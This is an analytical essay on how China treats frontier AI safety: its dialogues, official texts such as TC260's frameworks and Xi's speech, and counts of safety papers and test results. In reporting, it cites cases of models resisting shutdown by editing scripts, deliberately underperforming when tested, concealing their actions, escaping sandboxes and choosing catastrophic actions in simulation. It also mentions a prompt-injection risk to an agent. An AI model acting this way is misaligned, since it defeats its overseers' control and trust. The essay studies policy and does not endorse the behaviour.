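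Tse's own impression fits this fairly well. He told Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, that he was hearing more discussion in China of cybersecurity and of protecting critical infrastructure from frontier models. Concordia AI's forum may therefore have been a poor guide to the conference as a whole. This isn't a fault in the forum, since hosting one on subjects that everybody already discussed would have little point. But a foreign guest who spent the week at safety events could easily have overestimated how much Chinese developers worry about loss of control.

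In January 2026 Concordia AI held a session in Singapore on some of the same material, with support from the government's media and technology regulator. The session covered updates from the International AI Safety Report and Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework, both of which Concordia AI had helped to write.

### Briefings to American companies

Concordia AI was briefing Western organisations long before its 2026 tour. After its first report came out in October 2023, it presented the findings to more than a dozen of them, including Google DeepMind, the Frontier Model Forum, the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change and two Washington think tanks, Brookings and the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

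Concordia AI staff visited the United States in autumn 2026. Maxwell reports that they went to OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October to brief employees, including technical staff, on China's approach to AI safety. They also met technology companies in New York and Washington and appeared at an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley. Tse and Ng said the discussions covered Chinese research, Chinese safety concerns and the possibility of coordinating an international slowdown in AI development.

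The slowdown is the most striking topic. According to Ng, American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would match an American slowdown, and how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks. Maxwell doesn't report how Ng and Tse answered, though the answers matter more than the questions. A private organisation can describe Chinese opinion and explain official statements, but it cannot make promises on Beijing's behalf. If an OpenAI engineer came away thinking that China would reciprocate, that belief would rest only on Concordia AI's forecast.

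Concordia AI seems to have publicised the trip very little. Its newsletter published briefs on 15 and 29 October, the first on the prospects for US-China talks and the second on Chinese export controls, and neither headline mentions a visit to America. The public account comes mainly from a Politico article, which Maxwell summarises and for which Concordia AI's staff were evidently an important source. The silence may be because American hosts did not want a Chinese visitor to advertise the meetings. The Trump administration was considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, and two Republican lawmakers had reportedly opened an investigation into such use.

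### How the scientists' dialogues differ

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the Safe AI Forum organises, have a much fuller public record. Bengio, Stuart Russell, Zhang Ya-Qin and Andrew Yao, a Chinese winner of computing's Turing Award, started them in October 2023. *Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin* (2026), a notice in Chinese from Tsinghua University, lists five meetings, held in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in April 2026.

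The Shanghai meeting ran from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before WAIC. The participants warned in a joint statement that future systems might deceive people and escape their control. They asked developers to give assurances of safety and called for more research on AI that is safe by design. They also wanted the behaviour of AI systems to be subject to red lines that countries could verify. Concordia AI noticed a change from earlier statements, which had placed most of the danger in the future. This time the signatories wrote that some systems had already shown the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts".

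A signed statement commits people in public. The signers of the Shanghai statement include Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Stepfun. Anybody can see who signed and who didn't, and compare the text with the previous year's. When Concordia AI briefs a company, the staff learn from people who know China well and can ask them awkward questions, but nobody signs anything. Scientists in the dialogues speak as experts on the technology, whereas Ng and Tse are useful to OpenAI because they know China. Tse has done some of both, as he also signed the Shanghai statement.

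The organisers invite people who already worry about AI, which makes the scientists' agreement less surprising. The same people also meet repeatedly. All four founders of the dialogues joined Tse, Xue and Zhou on the steering committee for the 2026 scientific exchange. Xue and Zhou also took part in the Shanghai dialogue and spoke at Concordia AI's 2026 forum. A long list of events can therefore exaggerate how many people in China support this work.

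In spring 2024, Concordia AI tried to count such dialogues and found eight Track 1.5 or Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, only two of which focused on frontier safety. A comparable figure for later years is hard to find. More meetings have taken place since then, including three more of the scientists' dialogues and the 2025 crisis workshop, but a new total would depend heavily on whether a series counted as one dialogue or each session counted separately.

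The topics also seem to be shifting. In London the scientists concentrated on AI-driven cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. They warned that, on current trends, people with limited technical skill might within a year be able to use some cyberattack methods that only states now have. Graylin considered this kind of misuse the more promising topic for cooperation with China. The scientists may have chosen it for that reason, or because the models had become much better at hacking.

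### Following one idea: red lines

If dialogues influence governments, some ideas should appear in dialogues before they appear in official texts. The red lines Tse proposed in Seoul are a fair test, because the phrase is easy to recognise and the relevant events are dated.

Premier Li Qiang's remark about AI red lines is weak evidence that these meetings influenced Chinese leaders. Concordia AI's spring 2024 report records that Li, answering a question at Davos in January 2024, spoke of red lines that AI must not cross, in order to avoid existential risks. This was before the scientists agreed on their five red lines in Beijing and four months before Tse addressed the ministers in Seoul, so he cannot have got the idea from either. He could have got it from the first scientists' dialogue or the discussions at Bletchley Park, both in late 2023. But "red line" (*hongxian*) is also an everyday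 term in Chinese government, used for years for limits such as the minimum area of farmland that the country must keep, so Li's advisers could have chosen it without a foreign scientist suggesting it.

The idea of red lines moved from dialogues into a document that Concordia AI helped to write. At WAIC in 2024, Zhou proposed yellow lines as warnings and red lines as limits for AI. A year later, his laboratory and Concordia AI published a joint framework for developers, with red lines and earlier warning signs for seven areas of risk. Two of these areas, deception and self-replication, were also on the Beijing scientists' list that Tse had quoted in Seoul. The link between the dialogues and the framework is quite strong, as the same people were involved at each step. However, the framework is guidance from a state-backed laboratory, and no Chinese company has to follow it.

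China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at WAIC in July 2025, is closer to an official text. Concordia AI's list of the plan's safety provisions includes emergency response and shared platforms for safety tests whose results countries would recognise, but not red lines. The two provisions resemble Tse's second and third proposals in Seoul. The testing proposal also has an earlier official source, a UN General Assembly resolution calling for testing and evaluation that China co-sponsored in March 2024, two months before Tse's speech. Concordia AI points out that the organisers issued the plan in the conference's name and that nobody has identified a government body that will carry it out.

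In the same week, the scientists in Shanghai were still asking for red lines, which suggests that governments had not adopted them after Seoul.

The Carnegie Endowment makes the best outside case for influence, though on attitudes to AI safety in general rather than on a specific proposal. It traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. It argues that senior Chinese figures, by attending the Bletchley Park summit and signing an international statement about the risk of human extinction, helped make AI safety a legitimate concern for policymakers at home, though one that ranked below economic growth. This is plausible, since officials who had never thought about runaway AI might take it more seriously after seeing eminent Chinese scientists discuss it with foreign governments. On this account, the credit would go mainly to the scientists and the hosts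 who invited them. Concordia AI may have helped by putting such people in touch with one another.

Scientists also have more direct routes to the leadership. Zheng Nanning, a former university president, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and warned at WAIC three months later that AI that controls its own training could escape human control. Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, that July. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised similar dangers with the officials he met, but the official summaries don't specify which risks they discussed.

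Chinese leaders' speeches can sound like the work of AI safety researchers without having been influenced by them. Paul Triolo, who attended WAIC in 2026, recalls in his part of the account by Graylin and colleagues that after Xi's speech there, a leading AI safety researcher joked that the passages on safety "could have been written by me". Xi's speechwriters may have absorbed the researchers' arguments, or they may equally have been reacting to the same advances in AI as everyone else. According to Graylin's contacts, the regulators' daily work had changed much less than the speeches.

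### Private talks and the case for them

Private meetings are even harder to assess, because outsiders may not know that they happened. In July and October 2023, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva, including people from Tsinghua and state-backed institutions. The *Financial Times* first reported the talks in January 2024, according to DailyAI, and Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* gives a similar account. A count of publicly reported dialogues at the end of 2023 would therefore have missed both meetings.

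The guest list also limited what those talks could achieve. Insiders said that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, three of the biggest Chinese developers, did not attend. The American companies could speak about their own models, but the Chinese experts could at most relay the discussions to the firms building China's models.

Secrecy lets company employees admit safety problems that their employers would never let them mention in public. It also prevents anyone from later showing that a conversation led to a new policy. Attendance is poor evidence of influence, because some guests come because they already agree, some want to learn what a rival is doing, and some would find it rude to refuse.

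Participants in such talks have answers to this, and the better ones don't depend on changing anyone's policy. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports the view of former American officials that safety talks show Washington how far China's AI has advanced and where its risks and weaknesses lie. They were discussing official talks, but private ones could be informative in the same way. However, this argument is uncomfortable for a Chinese organisation to rely on, because Beijing would have good reason to restrict the meetings if it came to see them mainly as a source of intelligence for the United States.

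Graylin makes a different argument, citing the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies accepted rules for avoiding accidents even though both expected to remain adversaries. He thinks talks on AI are worthwhile if they improve on the present situation and give each side something it can check. He suggests a shared vocabulary for AI incidents and a set of safety tests that both countries recognise. Several people he met in Shanghai also told him, without his raising the subject, that they favoured an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the work of the UN's nuclear agency.

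Concordia AI makes a more modest defence of meetings that produce nothing definite. It wrote that at the 2025 ministerial meeting at WAIC, officials could at least learn which problems other countries found most pressing. That is probably true, but it would be true of almost any meeting. Graylin's standard is more useful because a dialogue can fail it. The American and Chinese governments will need to decide what counts as an incident in order to use the incident channel they agreed on in September 2026. If they publish a definition, researchers could compare it with earlier proposals from the unofficial dialogues and look for wording that officials were unlikely to have come up with on their own.

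## Reading official Chinese documents: what they say about catastrophic risk

Concordia AI rests much of its case on official documents, which anyone who reads Chinese can check, whereas outsiders can rarely trace what a meeting changed. Tse made the case most compactly in a 2025 article for *Time*, beginning with China's leaders. Xi Jinping had chaired a rare Politburo study session on AI that April and warned of "unprecedented" risks. In January, Ding Xuexiang, the country's top technology official, had told the Davos forum that a driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. Tse then listed what the state had done. China's national emergency plan includes AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. Regulators require safety assessments before a generative AI product launches, and they had recently removed more than 3,500 products that broke the rules. China had also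 issued more national AI standards in six months than in the previous three years combined.

Tse concluded that safety is a political priority in China and that Americans who cite Chinese indifference as a reason to race are mistaken. He also thought Washington was missing an opportunity by not resuming official talks on AI risk.

Few people dispute these facts, but the conclusion depends on what "safety" means. An American reader of *Time* will probably think of disasters, while a Chinese regulator enforcing *anquan* rules may be acting against an unregistered app or a chatbot that departs from the official position on Taiwan. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment article, control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules. Most of the 3,500 removals therefore probably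 had little to do with catastrophe. The emergency plan is better evidence because the government expects its officials to prepare for the dangers listed there, though the listing places no requirements on AI developers.

Concordia AI's long reports have been more careful than the op-ed, starting with the 2023 edition, which found that regulators were not yet using their powers against frontier risks. Concordia AI released the latest edition on 14 July 2026, three days before the Shanghai conference at which Xi spoke opened, so it does not include the year's strongest official language. The newsletter covered some of that language in September, under the headline that China's AI regulator "flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks". However, a regulator can flag a danger without requiring anyone to act on it, so readers need a way to tell warnings from requirements.

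### How to read a Chinese policy text

A careful reader checks who issued the document, whether it is binding, what *anquan* ("safety" or "security") means in the passage, and whether the passage imposes a duty or only expresses concern. Concordia AI's newsletter helps with some of this by separating each document's background and content from Concordia's view of the implications.

The issuer of an official document is easy to get wrong. When version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out in September 2026, China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reported in English that "the Chinese government issued" it. The official notice, which Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) republished from the regulator's WeChat account, names TC260, a technical committee, as the issuer. Research institutes and companies helped with the drafting, guided by the Cyberspace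 Administration, the country's most powerful regulator of the internet and AI. The framework therefore has less authority than a document issued by the whole government, but more than one backed only by a technical committee.

Frameworks, reports and essays aren't binding, unlike laws and ministry rules, but Chinese guidance can become binding quickly. TC260 published the first framework in September 2024 and took only four months to draft a plan for the standards that would implement it. Sheehan and Singer report that some of those standards were in force by October 2025, and they expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster than the United States has done with a similar one. A framework can therefore give early notice of a rule. However, the standards they mention as already in force cover the labelling of AI-generated content rather than runaway systems.

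*Anquan* can be hard to interpret even within a single text. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI on 13 September 2026. Reuters reported his warning that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reported that the minister's six main risks included a threat to the security of the political regime. Someone who quoted only one of these reports could present Chen as concerned mainly with cybersecurity or mainly with censorship, depending on which they chose.

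The words for control also need careful reading. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the 2026 Shanghai conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies explains that "controllable" (*kekong*) can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The Carnegie Endowment found that senior leaders who called for "controllable" AI in earlier years seemed to mean national security and sovereign control. Framework 2.0 uses "loss of control" (*shikong*) for runaway AI but also for knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons reaching people who might misuse it, so a researcher who only counted the phrase would confuse runaway AI with terrorism.

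### One passage from Framework 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has a short passage on models that behave in ways people don't expect. TC260 writes that, to finish a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safeguards. It may even deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

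A box next to the passage gives examples from industry reports. Some models kept working after users told them to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Some recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done. Others broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to improve their test scores.

The passage shows what experts working for the internet regulator were willing to publish. TC260 released the framework at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event where version 2.0 had also appeared. In 2025, Sheehan and Singer took that choice of venue as a sign that version 2.0 was mainly for a domestic audience, and the same reasoning applies to version 3.0. However, the English translation and the release shortly before Xi's visit to Washington might suggest that version 3.0 was written for Americans.

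Nobody has to obey the passage. TC260 describes the framework's purpose as building practical consensus on preventing and managing AI risks.

*Anquan* clearly means technical danger here, since the passage has nothing to do with political speech. Elsewhere in the chapter, TC260 also uses the word for the risk that attackers will trick a model into producing illegal information, and for the risk that foreign countries will cut off supplies of chips and software. It lists the supply risk under the English heading "Inherent safety risks of AI". An American diplomat who agreed to cooperate on everything in the chapter would be agreeing to discuss American export controls.

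The passage expresses concern that models "may" do these things and describes the reported cases as raising "new challenges", but it imposes no duty. TC260 comes closer to a duty in its opening principles, where it calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control. However, the Chinese sentence has no grammatical subject, so it doesn't specify who is responsible. TC260 also names no model or company, so a Chinese developer could read the examples as describing other companies' products.

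Version 1.0, according to Reuters, could not rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. Version 2.0 added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first. It also adopted the principle of "preventing loss of control", which a later expert commentary on the regulator's website linked to threats to human survival. Both versions described future possibilities, but by version 3.0 the list of flaws in models included taking resources without permission alongside hallucination (making things up), with reported cases.

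TC260 also writes in the new preface that AI is already showing signs of recursive self-improvement. It says that whether progress will outrun human foresight and control needs attention and vigilance. Western safety researchers have quite similar worries. A few lines later, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority". In the same paragraph, it calls for research into agreed norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

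Version 2.0 described some dangers in more detail than foreigners might expect. It proposed keeping sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data, and recommended circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered its treatment of extreme risks one of its most important changes. But Version 2.0 covered nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer could not tell from the text how the Party ranked them.

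### The main texts, from binding rules to Party theory

The table orders the main texts by how firmly they bind AI developers. A national law formally outranks a ministry's rules, but the registration rules affect developers far more.

| Text | Issuer and date | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI registration rules | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries, 2023 | Anyone offering a chatbot to the Chinese public |
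| Cybersecurity Law amendment | National legislature, October 2025 | Mainly the state, which it gives general tasks on AI |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, versions 1.0 to 3.0 | TC260, 2024 to 2026 | Nobody, though standards may follow |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan | Shanghai AI conference, July 2025 | Nobody |
| AI safety report | CAICT, November 2025 | Nobody |
| Essay on an "intelligence explosion" | *Qiushi*, November 2026 | Nobody, though officials read the journal for the Party's thinking |

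The registration rules are the strongest evidence that China is prepared to hold AI products back, but they do the least to show that it does so out of fear of catastrophe. According to the China Media Project, a research group that analyses Chinese official language, the safety standard for generative AI that took effect in November 2025 requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. Developers must also guard against 31 risks, and violations of "core socialist values" top the list.

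CAICT, a ministry think tank, has described the same pattern. According to Concordia AI, CAICT found that foreign safety tests tend to concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

The state could still use the same gate to block a model that was too good at hacking. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, expected Xi's July 2026 speech to lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group wrote in the same forum that China so far places only modest requirements on the underlying models and focuses on how people apply them.

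The Cyberspace Administration and other bodies went a little further in their May 2026 guidelines for AI agents. According to Reuters, developers must get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the risks. "Operational" suggests an agent that bungles a task or exceeds its permissions more than one that seeks power, but being able to stop the agent would help in either case.

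The Cybersecurity Law amendment put AI into a national law, which gives the subject some permanence. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes the amendment as a policy signal that creates no new binding duties for developers. This is a restrained assessment, given that Concordia wants Americans to be impressed by Chinese AI policy. China still has no general AI law. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer. A foreign ministry official told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research on wider AI legislation.

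Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposes that such a law include a "safety valve", the power for the State Council to suspend the development or use of particular high-risk AI technologies. He cites warnings that superintelligent systems could threaten human survival. Concordia AI presents his essay as a sign that senior legal scholars are thinking about extreme risks, but adds that Zhou admits Chinese lawyers have no consensus on the need for a general law. Geopolitechs is more dismissive of this kind of writing, observing that academic debates on AI governance seem to have limited influence on policy.

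TC260 made agent safety one of six priorities for its standards work in 2026 and published a report on the subject. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* notes that the report deals mostly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. It also covers limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia AI interprets as a sign of some concern about human control. TC260 proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two.

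The interest in agents grew partly out of ordinary security problems. In March 2026 China's cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, leak data. The Ministry of State Security then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", warning users that the agent could spread misinformation. Concordia AI reported that the phrase passed a million views on the social network RedNote. Chinese officials evidently responded quickly to a risk that people could already see.

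The Global AI Governance Action Plan places no obligations on Chinese developers, and Concordia AI considered its implementation unclear. Experts have made stronger proposals in similar settings. In a November 2025 report, a committee of the World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration organises, called for international emergency procedures that could include suspending dangerous experiments and halting the use of a model. About 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed to the report. Concordia AI noted that the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI, and concluded that experts, not yet the top leadership, were driving the discussion of frontier risk there.

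#### CAICT's ranking

CAICT's November 2025 report is useful because it ranks risks instead of only listing them. The ranking depends on how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. Severe and likely harms that already occur in current systems get high priority. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority because they are common but less serious. Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) get "medium-low" priority. The report describes the harm as extremely severe but unlikely in the near term, and the technology as immature. It still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

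This ranking is awkward for Tse's argument, but his own organisation, Concordia AI, reported it prominently. Concordia AI was also surprised that CAICT's report didn't discuss biological, chemical or nuclear misuse, because CAICT's president had stressed those dangers in public. ChinAI's translation of CAICT's work, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, lists "value alignment lapses" among "unknown risks", so CAICT's researchers know the foreign debate well.

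The authors may think a danger is real even if they rank it low, because any method that gives weight to near-term likelihood will put an unprecedented disaster low on the list until something like it begins to happen. Reuters mentions that escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and that the Chinese model Kimi K3 got past the barriers of its testing environment in a British test in August. TC260 wrote about breakouts of this sort in September. CAICT's ranking from November 2025 is therefore a poor guide to what its staff would write now.

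#### Xi's speech and the *Qiushi* essay

Legal force is a poor measure of political weight in China. Xi Jinping's speeches are not law, but ministries take their direction from them. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control" and explicitly mentioned loss of control. Arcesati believes this was his first known use of the term specifically about AI. Lu noticed that safety had a prominent place in the speech, though it usually comes near the end of leaders' speeches on AI. She connects this with the progress of Chinese models, since officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as distant while other countries were building them.

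Xi also distinguished between "inherent and secondary" risks, which Arcesati reads as a possible hint that he worries about flaws in how models are designed. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because TC260 classifies risks using the same two terms, and its "inherent" category includes biased data and interrupted chip supplies as well as models that deceive their testers. Xi's speechwriters may simply have borrowed TC260's terms.

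The strongest wording appeared in an essay published in mid-November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the essay warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The translation "intelligence explosion" is debatable, since some Chinese readers understand the original phrase, *zhineng baofa*, more loosely as a burst of intelligence.

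The essay's standing is also uncertain. jacquesthibs notes that some may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that it doesn't call for a slowdown. Still, it is hard to dismiss as one academic's opinion, because the Party uses *Qiushi*, its top theory journal, to explain its thinking to its members. The essay probably best supports the conclusion that officials now regard talk of human extinction as acceptable in Party circles. Another *Qiushi* essay, published the day before Xi's July speech, had a different emphasis. Arcesati read it as a sign that the Party might be adopting a wider idea of human control, in which people keep their judgement and power in an age of AI.

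### What outside analysts make of the same texts

Most outside analysts accept the wording of these documents and argue about how much it matters. Sheehan and Singer are fairly close to Concordia AI, which has organised a workshop with the Carnegie Endowment. They consider Framework 2.0 a useful guide to what Chinese experts fear and to the standards that may follow. They also judge that China puts development ahead of risk in both rhetoric and practice, and that its talk of safety had until then been mostly symbolic.

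Concordia AI can reply that safety can come second and still matter, and Tse was disputing the claim that China doesn't care about it at all. Ding's remark about brakes partly supports Tse, since it presents safety as something that makes speed possible. But someone who mainly wants fast AI development could say the same thing. Ding didn't specify what would make China slow down, and none of the official texts name a level of danger at which developers would have to stop.

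A 2025 article in AI Frontiers is harsher, concluding that China's frontier safety community had taken little substantive action. Singer co-wrote it, so it isn't fully independent of Carnegie's reading. Its main example is CnAISDA. The network's founding document mentions early warning thresholds for AI that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", yet the network had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. The article also settled whether the government backs CnAISDA, reporting that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main economic planning body, had publicly confirmed it.

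A weak network is little evidence about the regulators, who work through other bodies. Concordia AI could also cite documents published since, including the agent guidelines and Framework 3.0. The guidelines are a reasonable answer because they direct developers to build particular abilities. The framework adds to what AI Frontiers already considered too many words. Whether companies have kept their own safety promises is a separate question that documents alone can't settle.

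Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, disputes the belief that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are converging, and he names Sheehan, Singer and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, among those who encourage it. Colville found that ten of the 17 companies behind the December 2024 safety pledge had also contributed to the standard that puts socialist values first. He infers that the signatories probably understood "safety" largely as political security.

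Some of Colville's best examples come from sample questions that one of the standard's drafting bodies helped write. These classify efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as potentially "undermining national unity". When the China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, two gave stock replies about the government's good work. The third named some programmes but also praised the government.

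This is convincing evidence of censorship, but a weaker guide to everything Chinese companies and regulators mean by *anquan*, because the same engineers can filter political speech in one test and check whether a model helps with weapons in another. TC260's passage on deceptive models would make no sense as a rule about political content. The sample questions are also a commercial supplement, not part of the official standard. Colville is more persuasive on priorities, however, because the content tests are compulsory and the passage on deception is optional.

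Lee asks whose control Xi has in mind. If Xi means the Party's, foreigners who think he shares their fears are misreading him. Sheehan and Singer partly answer this by arguing that an AI that escaped human control would escape the Party's control too. A government that doesn't tolerate independent trade unions has strong reason to fear such an AI.

The two positions lead to different expectations about an AI system that is dangerous but obedient. Western safety researchers would worry about a model that faithfully helped a small group hold on to power, while a Party official might see that model as safe. The official might also refuse to let foreign inspectors examine it, even if their tests could reveal a hidden fault. So Lee's objection limits what foreigners can expect Beijing to do about runaway AI, but it doesn't refute the claim that Beijing fears it.

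Analysts disagree more directly about whether China's leaders believe that AI might escape control. In September 2026, Reuters wrote that the authorities consider the possibility serious enough to plan for. Two weeks later, The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reported that many people in China see warnings of doom as remote and distinctly Western. The article suggested that if an AI went rogue, Beijing could simply switch it off, shut down the internet and round up the people responsible.

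Both accounts could be accurate. Officials may plan for an escaped AI much as they do for a flood, as an emergency that a strong enough state can contain. Western researchers who fear a much more intelligent system doubt that anyone would get the chance to shut it down. None of the Chinese texts makes clear whether its writers share this doubt, although the *Qiushi* essay comes closest.

Arcesati found it unclear, even after Xi's speech, whether China's leaders worry about alignment in the sense that foreign safety researchers do. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects Chinese statements about extreme risks and gives a more hopeful reading, closer to Concordia AI's. MIRI is an American group that thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone and wants an international agreement to prevent it. Like Concordia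 AI, it has an interest in finding a willing partner in China. Many of the available statements also come from scientists, whose opinions may differ from those of the officials they advise.

Published documents are also limited as evidence of what people in China think. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate*, attributes that debate's quietness to "control, not consent". If critics of official policy can't publish freely, Chinese texts will show more agreement than exists. Those critics might want stricter limits on AI or looser ones.

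## Counts and surveys: papers, published test results, company commitments and opinion

Counts of papers and test results are less open to interpretation than a Party journal, though someone still has to choose what to count. Two counts from 2026 seem to conflict. Concordia AI found that Chinese researchers were publishing far more papers on frontier AI safety than two years earlier. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, found that China's leading developers had published safety-test results for fewer than one in 25 of their models.

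### Papers on frontier safety

The first two figures in the table come from Concordia AI's spring 2024 report, and the rest come from EconoTimes's coverage of the July 2026 edition.

| Period | Papers a month | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 | Seven-month average |
| November 2023 to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 | Six-month average |
| June 2025 | About 36 | One month |
| April 2026 | 57 | One month |

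Output rose almost fourfold in about two years, and by 58 per cent in the last ten months. Single months are less reliable than averages because researchers often release papers around conference deadlines.

Scientists everywhere have also been posting more papers. If monthly submissions to arXiv, the preprint server where many AI researchers post their work, roughly doubled over the same two years, the fourfold rise in Chinese safety papers would mean that their share of everything on the server roughly doubled. If arXiv grew steadily, it would have grown by about a third in the last ten months, and the gain in share over that period would be closer to a fifth.

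This is only a rough correction, because AI papers have probably multiplied faster than papers in fields such as astronomy. A better comparison would be with all Chinese papers on large AI models. If those also rose fourfold, safety has the same share of Chinese researchers' attention as before.

For its 2024 count, Concordia AI collected papers and preprints to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It included only research on large models or on AI models for science, which excluded many safety papers about smaller systems. It also left out most work on protecting AI systems from attack, such as securing a model's weights against theft. These rules defined the dataset clearly, but they also mean that the count can rise without anyone becoming more worried about AI. A researcher who studied small models in 2023 and switched to large ones by 2026, as much of the field did, would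 have entered the count because of that switch alone.

EconoTimes doesn't mention whether Concordia AI kept the same rules for the 2026 figures. The rules for listing "key research groups" have changed at least once. Concordia AI listed 13 groups in October 2023 and 11 in May 2024, because it had begun to require that each group include a senior author of at least three frontier safety papers. The 2026 edition lists 28. If the 2024 requirement still applies, the increase is strong evidence that the field is growing, since a group can't qualify with only one or two papers.

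Universities host 20 of the 28 groups, and Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote about one paper in ten. The company share is harder to establish, because an industry safety paper counted as Chinese did not necessarily come from a Chinese company's engineers in China. The 2024 list included Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and ByteDance's Responsible AI team, though Concordia AI noted that ByteDance's researchers in the United States had done the relevant work.

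The papers vary in how closely they concern catastrophe. The 2024 count included work on watermarking AI text and detecting deepfakes, and Concordia AI highlighted a Shanghai AI Laboratory test of whether models respect Chinese values such as harmony. Other papers are much closer to foreign safety researchers' concerns. In early 2025, Concordia AI picked out papers including *Nuclear Deployed*, by researchers from Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, among others. They ran 14,400 simulated decisions with 12 leading models in settings such as war and pandemics. Many of the models chose catastrophic actions without being told to, then tried to hide what they had done.

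Concordia AI also tried to judge quality, and found that eight of the 11 groups in 2024 had a senior safety researcher who had won or been nominated for a major conference prize, or who ranked in the top 2 per cent of their field by citations. Concordia AI admitted that these measures were incomplete and out of date. They mostly reflect earlier work, so they are better evidence that able people had moved into safety research than that the research was good.

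### Published test results

SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Nine of those models, or 1.1 per cent of all releases, had a result available by launch. Results for the other 22 came after launch, too late to stop the release of an open-weight model.

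SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The summary doesn't explain the remaining 13, which presumably came with some safety information but no test result that SemiAnalysis could tie to the particular model. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025) describes an example of such information, an Alibaba report on the company's alignment measures, content-screening tools and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A reader could learn a fair amount about Alibaba's methods from such a report without finding out how a given model performed.

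The companies may also have run tests they didn't publish, as the summary acknowledges. Developers must give officials safety assessments before launch but don't have to share them with anyone else. Some outside test results are also hard to trace to particular models. In July 2025 CAICT, the ministry think tank, reported on 15 models from three companies, including two from DeepSeek. ChinAI notes that CAICT's tests have identified serious risks but that most of the reported results are anonymous. A model could therefore have failed a government-affiliated test and still appear among the 813.

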